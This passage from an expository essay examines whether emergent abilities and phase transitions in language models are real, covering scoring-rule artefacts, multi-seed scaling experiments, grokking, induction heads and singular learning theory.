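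Wei, Tay and colleagues soon combined the two terms in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt's essay and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above chance, a change "also known as a phase transition". For that term they cited a 1987 paper by Huberman and Hogg, who had studied sharp thresholds in AI programs that search for solutions.

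### The curves of 2022

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each point on the curves that Wei and colleagues collected represents a separately trained model. The horizontal axis shows training computation on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows the score on a task. In the table below, GPT-3 is OpenAI's model, and LaMDA and PaLM are Google's.

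| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Mathematical word problems, with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts | PaLM | 540 billion |

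The last row shows why the curves impressed people. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected its architecture was to blame. PaLM, with a broadly similar architecture, did better than chance at 540 billion, which no one would have predicted by extending the flat part of the curve.

Wei and colleagues pointed out that factors other than size also mattered. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data may explain the difference. Training models to follow instructions seemed at first to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers later made it work with 11 billion. These thresholds therefore depended on the training methods of 2020 to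 2022 as much as on the abilities themselves.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer earns a mark. If errors are independent, the score is p¹⁰.

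| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the first model lacks the ability and the last one has it, although the average number of wrong tokens halves at each step. A small test exaggerates the effect because the first model has a 55% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

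To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The loss here is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If it equals (N/c)^α, with c a constant and α negative, then the share of perfect answers of length L is

exp(−L(N/c)^α)

If quadrupling the model's size halves its loss (α = −1/2), the curve for ten-token answers has the same shape on a logarithmic axis as the curve for one-token answers, but is shifted to models a hundred times larger. The apparent critical size therefore depends on the length of the answer the test requires. GPT-3 models had to be larger to succeed at four- and five-digit sums than at three-digit ones, which fits this pattern.

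The formula gives a gradual rise, however. Going from 1% to 60% perfect answers takes an 80-fold increase in size. The rise looks abrupt on published graphs partly because they include so few models. PaLM came in three sizes, of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a rise that long would span the whole series.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two, and this acceleration makes the result look like a jump. If the answer has three digits and the errors are independent, a rough estimate of the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each figure, or 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling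 at first and then by about 13, without the acceleration seen in the original figures.

Multiple-choice tests use a different rule, giving a mark only if the model ranks the correct option highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the score as the probability that a continuous quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. If Z rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in model size, and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score goes from 2% to 98% as the model grows 2.5-fold. With a standard deviation of 1, the model must grow 10,000-fold for the same rise. An ability can therefore appear suddenly on a test whose questions are about equally hard and gradually on one that mixes easy and hard questions.

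### What Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested GPT-3 models on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or changed to correct an answer, scores improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance at producing perfect answers.

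Schaeffer and colleagues next went through the published results on BIG-Bench and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and over 92% of them appeared under two rules, exact string match and the multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

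Researchers have also created such jumps on purpose by changing how they score networks. Networks that compress and rebuild small photographs get smoothly better as they grow, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff. Networks that identify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several in a row right.

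The experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but they are weaker evidence that scoring rules produced most of the published jumps. OpenAI offered four GPT-3 sizes at the time, and the largest two, at 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, were 26-fold apart. A line between two points that far apart looks smooth even if performance jumps somewhere between them. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench scores use those two rules. If most do, most jumps would appear under them even if the rules didn't cause the jumps.

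Schaeffer and colleagues warned that a search across more than 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families could turn up apparent jumps by chance alone. They put the number of combinations at about a million. The product is nearer 88,000, but the warning still applies. They did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that matter to users

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), replied that exact match is often what people want. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is little evidence of whether the model can add. This is a good reply when the question is whether a tool is usable. In the ten-token example, going from 11% to 60% perfect answers could turn a useless assistant into a useful one, but it does not indicate a phase transition, because it could happen without anything inside the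 model reorganising.

Wei also wrote that smoother measures would be very valuable if they let researchers predict the jumps, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they did. The table above suggests how such a forecast would work. The number of wrong tokens halves at each step, so the next model should make 0.25 errors on average and answer perfectly 78% of the time. This works only if the trend continues and errors stay roughly independent. A forecaster who has only the exact-match scores of small models has almost no trend to extend, which matters if the ability is dangerous.

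Some of his counterexamples concerned how performance is measured. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the cross-entropy loss also has a large kink. On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply, and he doubted that a different scoring rule would smooth this out.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a broader test on two benchmarks, C-Eval and MMLU, the latter with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve when the loss on general text fell below a certain value. This is evidence that the scoring rule does not fully explain the sudden improvement. But the paper plotted performance against loss, not model size or amount of training. Late in training, it takes a lot of computation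 to reduce the loss slightly, so a change that is gradual in computation can look abrupt when plotted against loss.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a different sort of counterexample. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, processes text in successive layers. The paper describes a retrieval task that no transformer can solve without a minimum number of layers, which rises with the task's difficulty. No choice of scoring rule would give a shallower network the ability. Layers come in whole numbers, though, so this is a capacity requirement and doesn't involve any collective change.

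### Training many models of each size

The 2022 curves usually showed one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size that differed only in their random starting values. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful models rose gradually.

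An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the chance of learning it rises steadily with model size. Suppose that chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and a researcher trains one model at each. There is a 57% chance that the graph will show a clean step, with failures at every size up to some point and successes at every size after it. The step can fall in any of four places, so a second researcher who repeats the experiment may well find it somewhere else.

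Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule had produced the two groups. They replaced exact match with the largest loss on any single token in the answer, which varies continuously, and still found two groups. Their result differs from both earlier positions because individual models either learn the skill or fail to, but no fixed size separates the two outcomes.

A sudden change did appear at a much smaller size. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, but some models with three layers did. Three layers was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a researcher who tested only one model of each size would have put the threshold too high.

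Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset their final layers to random values 80 times, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, every copy scored roughly 25% or better. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level when MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture.

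A score near zero meant that the model had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Much of the jump therefore came from learning this format, and only some copies of the model went on to recover knowledge of the subjects. The copies also split into two groups by loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses had a single peak (p < 0.001).

Bimodality, here the split of models into two groups, is one of Zeeman's five signs of a cusp, and the evidence for it is better than it was for his model of aggression in dogs. The models at each size share their architecture and training data, so the two groups can't come from mixing different kinds of model, as they could in a herd of calves and cows. But bimodality alone does not establish a fold. The number of peaks can also depend on the scale of measurement, as with Cobb's density, though finding two peaks in both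 accuracy and loss makes the result more convincing.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in real language models. They tested ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task of repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the time varied between models.

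The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two saved versions, so scoring answers as right or wrong did not cause the jump. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

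This offers another explanation for critical sizes. If every model trains for the same number of steps and larger models usually learn a skill sooner, the skill seems to appear at the size where the typical learning time becomes shorter than the training run. Training the smaller models for longer might lower the threshold, although some of them might never learn the skill. We would still need to explain why learning is abrupt within a single run.

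### What would count as emergence

By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed but not ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still presents the jumps alongside the objection that they result from the scoring rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during training. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

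The literature may also overrepresent jumps. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gathered papers by searching Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities" and "Large Language model". Researchers who find smooth improvement have less reason to use the first phrase. Boettiger and Hastings found a similar bias in research on ecological collapses, where researchers had picked records because they ended in collapse.

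Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who study complex systems, think that most of this argument is about the wrong thing. In their view, a system shows emergence when it becomes possible to predict its behaviour from a shorter, higher-level description. Engineers, for example, predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program that works only when its last line is in place goes abruptly from useless to working without showing emergence.

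They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- a new internal organisation appears as a system gains parts;
- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that calls for a new description;
- the system uses compressed representations of its own;
- it finds a small set of basic elements with which to encode regularities;
- abilities learned on one task carry over to others.

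A benchmark score cannot establish most of these, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. They consider OthelloGPT a possible example. Researchers trained this model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb. The example also doesn't involve an ability appearing suddenly at some model size.

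They also object that temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model can mean the amount of training text, the number of parameters, or both. This seems too strong, because boiling depends on pressure as well as temperature, and a physicist can still follow one path through the two. The objection applies better to comparisons between models from different developers, where the data, architecture and training method all change along with size, as in the 14 tasks on which a smaller PaLM beat larger models.

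Their definition separates two questions that the word "emergence" had combined, whether a new ability will arrive without warning and whether the network has reorganised itself. Sudden gains still matter, because a forecaster needs to know whether to expect one even when the network has not reorganised itself.

### A claimed phase transition in a small transformer

In November 2025, a high-school student and an engineer made the most direct claim to have measured a phase transition in a language model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write one character at a time, using about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They trained it five times from different random starts and tracked its output over 600 epochs.

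They divided the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each, meaning those that appeared in the training text. Their main order parameter was the variance of this count divided by its mean. The ratio is 1 for events that occur independently at a constant average rate, with no upper limit on their number. For correct words it started near 1 and ended below it, while for incorrect words it started below 1 and ended near it. Around epochs 230 to 250, the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1, the variety of incorrect words peaked, and the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. They took the agreement between several measures as evidence of a real reorganisation.

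Most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word window then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. For incorrect words, the ratio is p. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The ratios swap places because the model makes fewer mistakes, even though the words are still independent.

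The other main measure, the distance between the observed counts and a Poisson distribution, has the same problem because it also grows with p. The brief return towards 1 could simply mean that mistakes became more common for a while, which would fit the peak in the variety of incorrect words. Agreement between measures that all depend on p adds little evidence. The lengthening of words, which recurred in all five runs, is better evidence of a rapid change, though it could still be a steep but smooth curve.

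Hong and Hong documented a quick improvement in spelling, but they did not test for finite-size effects. They used one model size, so they couldn't check whether the change sharpens as the network grows. They recommended that later work do this, estimate critical exponents, and test for hysteresis.

### Order parameters, predicted thresholds and hysteresis

The vocabulary of phase transitions has spread further than such tests. *Emergence* (2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, credits Wei and colleagues with making the phase-transition metaphor "concrete and rigorous", and counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper. But Wei and colleagues define emergence by the shape of a curve and offer no order parameter. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) proposes modelling emergent abilities as a thermodynamic phase transition that occurs when the knowledge stored in a growing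 network crosses a critical threshold. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the internal geometry of reasoning changes with scale in some subjects but not in mathematics. If so, there is no single critical size at which a model as a whole changes phase.

The graphs of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues are hard to use as evidence for phase transitions because model size is itself the control parameter. Physicists can vary a magnet's temperature at each size, but these graphs have no equivalent variable. A proper test needs a second control that can be varied at each model size, such as the share of relevant text in the training data.

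*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) sets out what such a test would look like. It gives, as a hypothesis, the standard formula for a system of size N with a control γ and a measured quantity m:

m ≈ N^(−β/ν) F((γ − γ_c)N^(1/ν))

Here γ_c is the critical value, β and ν are exponents, and F is one curve shared by all sizes. If the formula holds, plotting m multiplied by N^(β/ν) against (γ − γ_c)N^(1/ν) should put the results for every size on that curve. The choice of models is a problem. They range from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, but they come from several developers and so differ in much more than size. With so few sizes and three adjustable numbers, a good match would also be easier to get than it seems, which was one of the problems with the Gartree cusp.

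Zhao and colleagues' experiment with MMLU questions comes closer, because it varied the share of test questions and the size of the model separately. The larger model needed a smaller share, so the threshold moved. Showing that it also sharpened would require testing many model sizes and measuring, for each, the range of shares over which some runs succeed and others fail. The fraction of successful runs could then serve as an order parameter if it changed from near zero to near one over a range that kept shrinking as the models grew.

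None of these studies predicted a critical size and then confirmed it. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes fitting the trend of a continuous measure across smaller models, using it to predict the size at which the all-or-nothing score will take off, and comparing that prediction with the observed jump. The paper also specifies that a break in the continuous measure itself would count against its view that emergence is a scoring threshold. Zeeman was less specific about what would count against his catastrophe model of aggression in dogs.

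Nor did any of these studies find hysteresis in model size, and it isn't obvious what that would mean. Researchers train each size of language model from scratch, so no single model grows and then shrinks. Compression could stand in for shrinking, since developers often store a trained model's parameters with less precision to save memory. The 2025 survey of emergent abilities describes studies in which performance collapses abruptly at some level of compression. In these studies, larger models withstand more compression before the collapse. An experimenter could compare the amount of information in the parameters when an ability first appears in training with the amount when compression removes it.

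Hong and Hong cite one report of hysteresis in a neural network. It comes from a theoretical model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel of grokking, the late and abrupt improvement of a network that has already fitted its training examples. In that model, the jump occurs as regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) or training time increases, and does not depend on the network's size.

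## Sudden changes while a neural network trains

Researchers find jumps across model size by comparing a few separately trained models, but they can follow a change much more closely by saving copies of a single network as it trains. In 2022 researchers described two abrupt changes during training, grokking and the formation of induction heads, and explanations borrowed from physics soon followed.

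### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. They hid half of the table and trained on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the task was like a Sudoku puzzle. In their most dramatic run, the network answered the training questions almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 updates to its parameters. Its answers to the hidden half were little better than chance until about 100,000 updates, and became nearly perfect at about 1,000,000.

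The published graph makes the improvement look steeper than it was, because its time axis is logarithmic. If the rise began at 100,000 steps and ended near 1,000,000, it took about nine-tenths of the run. Power and colleagues also chose the settings to show how late the improvement can begin. They left out weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, although on another task it more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. On that task, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, each percentage point less data made learning take 40 to 50% longer.

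Later work showed how much the delay depends on the set-up. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic, by controlling the initial size of the parameters. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression, which has no layers that could reorganise. Late improvement alone is therefore not a sign of a phase transition.

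### A gradual change behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inner workings of a grokked network to see what it had learned. They had trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It fitted those sums early, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples.

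The network had learned to add by turning each number into an angle on a circle and combining the angles with school trigonometry. For each candidate answer c to the sum a + b, its output was close to a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the right answer every cosine is 1, so with equal weights they add up to 5. For an answer that is off by one, they add up to about −2.

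Nanda and colleagues then went back to the saved copies and calculated two new quantities. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those five are removed. Until epoch 1,400 the network just memorised the training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the rotation method was growing inside the network. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

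This is good evidence that the network did not switch methods all at once. The changes were not all smooth, since the restricted loss bends where grokking begins and the parameters then shrink sharply. The measures also gave no advance warning, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. They wrote that they could not predict when the change would come. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described progress measures as something researchers derive from the finished mechanism and then apply to earlier copies of the network.

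Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023 that did lead to new predictions. In their account, a memorising circuit and a rule-following circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller parameters to give the same output. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters as the number of training examples grows, but the rule-following circuit does not. A network that has grokked should therefore lose the rule if training continues on too few examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the experiments confirmed this effect, called ungrokking. An experimenter could test for hysteresis by then raising the number of examples and checking whether the rule returns at the same number at which it was lost.

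### Deriving a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, started from equations rather than a trained network. Their main model is a two-layer network that learns a rule they chose, in which the answer is a linear term plus a cubic term in the input's position along one direction. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's incoming weights and that direction, which is near 0 for a neuron that has not learned the rule and near 1 or −1 for one that has. In a large network, the probability of each overlap is proportional to the exponential of minus a potential, as in Cobb's stochastic cusp.

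The control parameter is a combination of settings:

u = n²s/(σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of examples, s sets the size of the output weights, σ² is the noise in training, d is the number of inputs and N is the number of neurons. For the rule tested, the valley at zero is the deepest until u reaches about 30.2. At that value, the valleys near 1 and −1 become as deep as the one at zero, and some neurons move into them while others stay, much as droplets form in a vapour.

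With their starting values (n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and s = 8/700), u reaches 30.2 when σ² is 0.18. Rubin and colleagues then trained ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes, and the networks began to learn the cubic part of the rule at about σ² = 0.18, where the theory had placed the transition. The change was sharper in larger networks, as expected for a phase transition.

However, this isn't quite a theory of grokking, because it varies the noise rather than the training time and so leaves out the delay. The approximation also treats the data as practically unlimited, which removes the gap between training and test performance. Hong and Hong cited the work as a report of hysteresis, but Rubin and colleagues trained their networks to equilibrium, and the state of a system at equilibrium doesn't depend on how it got there.

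*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) brings back the delay. It proposes that the network stays in an old valley after a deeper one has appeared, until the randomness of training on small batches of examples kicks it out. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If a network escapes after 1,000 steps, doubling the batch size would make it wait about a million, ignoring the constant in front. The paper demonstrates the mechanism in a simple model and makes predictions like this one for the standard grokking tasks. Nanda and colleagues found a steady approach before the change on modular addition, which is some evidence against the mechanism there, because a chance escape should not show one.

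### Testing grokking at different sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether the change sharpens with system size in networks that learn addition modulo a prime p. They treated p as the system size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. Their order parameter compares the five strongest directions in a network's internal activity with all the others, so it rises when the activity concentrates in a few directions. They trained 50 networks for each combination of ten shares and 13 primes, 6,500 in total, and then another 3,300 near the threshold.

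The change sharpened as p grew. Physicists test for a transition with a standard ratio, whose curves for different sizes cross at one point if there is one. Here the curves crossed near a share of 0.39. The peak in variation between runs also rose with p, and a formula in which the peaks grow without limit fitted them better than one in which they level off. Bi and colleagues also listed results that would have counted against their claim, such as crossings that drift with size, which few modellers did in the 1970s.

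In the runs near the threshold, the crossing moved to 0.418, and the researchers could not tell whether the transition was first-order or continuous. They compared it with only one simple formula for a gradual change. The runs also stopped at 40,000 steps, and networks with less data can take far longer to grok, so the threshold may partly reflect the length of the runs.

Researchers still have not agreed on a physical theory of grokking. Bi and colleagues list accounts that treat it as a first-order transition, as a critical point and as the slow relaxation of a glass. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved two simple models exactly, including their critical exponents, and compared the results with a simulated learning task. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes most studies for calling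 grokking a phase transition based on isolated quantities, without deriving how those quantities scale. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law for the time of grokking to 384 combinations of training settings. The law was fitted after the fact, but it can be tested on new combinations.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, described a sudden change in networks that learn from ordinary text. An attention head is a part of a transformer that, for each token, selects earlier tokens and passes on information from them. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue patterns. When a text contains "Mrs Dursley", the earlier head records at "Dursley" that "Mrs" came before it. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head finds that information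 and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from what it has already read by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The gain was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and then stayed there, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump. Models with one layer, which cannot form these heads, showed none of these changes. The researchers called the event a phase change, "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting".

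Olsson and colleagues took the name from the shape of the curves, but they then tested the mechanism. They altered the architecture so that one layer would be enough for an induction head, and one-layer models then showed the improvement, as predicted. Deeper models showed it earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of the gain. The evidence for large models is weaker, partly because some had only 15 saved copies from training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found, in a controlled task, that the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as the heads formed.

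Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculated how long an induction head should take to form. Their simplified two-layer transformer sees a list of N items with labels and has to recall the label of one item. They proved that training changes only 19 quantities, however large the network, and found by experiment that three of them, which control the attention in each layer and the final output, make up the induction head. The output quantity grows first, after a time proportional to N, and the other two follow after a time proportional to N². Doubling the list should therefore make the head take about four times as long to form, and the trained networks approached this pattern as the lists grew longer.

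This derivation contains no phase transition. Each of the three quantities is of little use until the others are in place, so they grow slowly at first and the last one grows fast. The proof assumes idealised inputs and a network that starts with every weight at zero, so it does not predict when the change happens in a real language model.

### The loss as a potential function

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is therefore a potential function that can be calculated, whereas Zeeman had no such function for dogs or governments. But Thom's theorem covers systems that have already settled at a minimum of the potential. During training the network is still moving toward a minimum, and the loss function stays the same if the training data do. A sudden drop in the loss after a plateau can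 simply mean that the network has left a nearly flat region.

For example, if a quantity x starts at one millionth and grows at the rate x(1 − x), it needs about 11.6 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 4.4 more to reach 0.9. On a graph, x seems to jump, although the equation never changes. Similarly, Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls a sudden spike in the loss a bifurcation only when a parameter is shown to cross a stability threshold.

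Learning causes true bifurcations in some networks. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) studied a network of 81 neurons in which each stable pattern of activity stores a memory. They repeatedly presented six random patterns while the connections between the neurons slowly adjusted. Here the activity is the state, and the connections are the controls. By freezing the connections at successive moments and analysing the equations, they found that memories form and vanish through bifurcations. The same bifurcations explain why the network abruptly forgets an old task when it learns a new one. They considered earlier claims of bifurcations in learning networks suggestive but not rigorous.

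### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, in which the number of training examples, n, serves as a control parameter for ordinary networks. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's parameters and updates these probabilities with each example. As n grows, most of the probability gathers around a few good solutions and can shift from one to another.

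The theory measures a solution's complexity by how many nearby settings do almost as well. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its loss rises as w² near the best setting. The settings whose loss is within 0.0001 of the best then cover a width of 0.02. If the loss instead rises as w⁴, like the flat floor at the tips of the diamond in Zeeman's machine, the width is 0.2. In general, the width is proportional to the allowed extra loss raised to a power k, called the local learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A flatter valley has a lower k and counts as simpler.

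Singularity theory, which includes catastrophe theory, studies points where a function loses its curvature in at least one direction. Neural networks have many flat directions because different parameter settings often give the same output.

For a solution with loss L per example and complexity k, the free energy is approximately

F = nL + k log n

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. This formula is half the BIC used in the stock-market tests, except that the BIC counts 1/2 for every parameter, no matter how flat the loss landscape is. The first term grows faster with the number of examples than the second, so a simple solution with a higher loss can be more probable than a complex one with a lower loss when there are few examples, and less probable when there are many.

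Suppose a complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a k that is higher by 5 than a simpler one. It becomes the preferred solution once 0.01n is greater than 5 log n, which happens at about n = 4,170.

| Examples | Free energy of the complex solution minus that of the simple one | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple solution |
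| 4,170 | 0.0 | even |
| 4,500 | −2.9 | 19 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 5,000 | −7.4 | 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

This transition happens without either valley appearing or vanishing, because Bayesian learning follows Maxwell's convention and always favours the valley with the lower free energy. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, and adding a constant of 2 to the free energy of the complex solution would delay the switch until about n = 4,390.

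### A test with pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on a network small enough to analyse exactly. It compresses six features into two numbers and then tries to rebuild them. Each feature has an arrow in the plane, and the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon, such as a pentagon that leaves one feature out or a hexagon that includes all six.

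The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a k of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a k of 8.5. With these numbers alone, the formula puts the switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for each solution and predicted about 600, so the constants matter a good deal at this scale. When they then drew samples from the Bayesian probabilities for data sets of different sizes, the hexagon became more probable than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, roughly as predicted.

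One objection is that engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path and does not weigh all the settings at once. When Chen and colleagues trained the same toy model by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough for the hexagon to dominate the Bayesian probabilities, they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon. They suggested that a barrier may separate the two. If so, the network would stay in its valley even though a better one exists, as Zeeman's delay rule assumes.

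They replied with a weaker claim, which they called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every jump during training should correspond to a Bayesian transition, but a Bayesian transition need not appear in training. The jumps they saw all led to a lower loss and a higher estimated complexity, as the theory requires, although their analysis of two of them was inconclusive. The hypothesis can be tested to some extent, because a jump to a simpler solution would be hard to reconcile with it.

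*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives a more pragmatic answer. It treats Bayesian learning as an idealisation of training, derives predictions from it, and tests them on networks trained in the usual way. One prediction is that a training example's influence on the network's other answers changes during training and peaks at the transitions. Treating Bayesian learning as an idealisation is a reasonable defence, since physicists use idealised models in the same way, but it makes the theory only as good as the predictions that pass these tests.

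### Stages in the training of transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the theory to a language model with about 3 million parameters and to a smaller transformer that solves regression problems. They cite Thom's 1972 book among their motivations. They estimated k for saved copies of both networks and divided training where the estimate levelled off, which gave five stages for each network.

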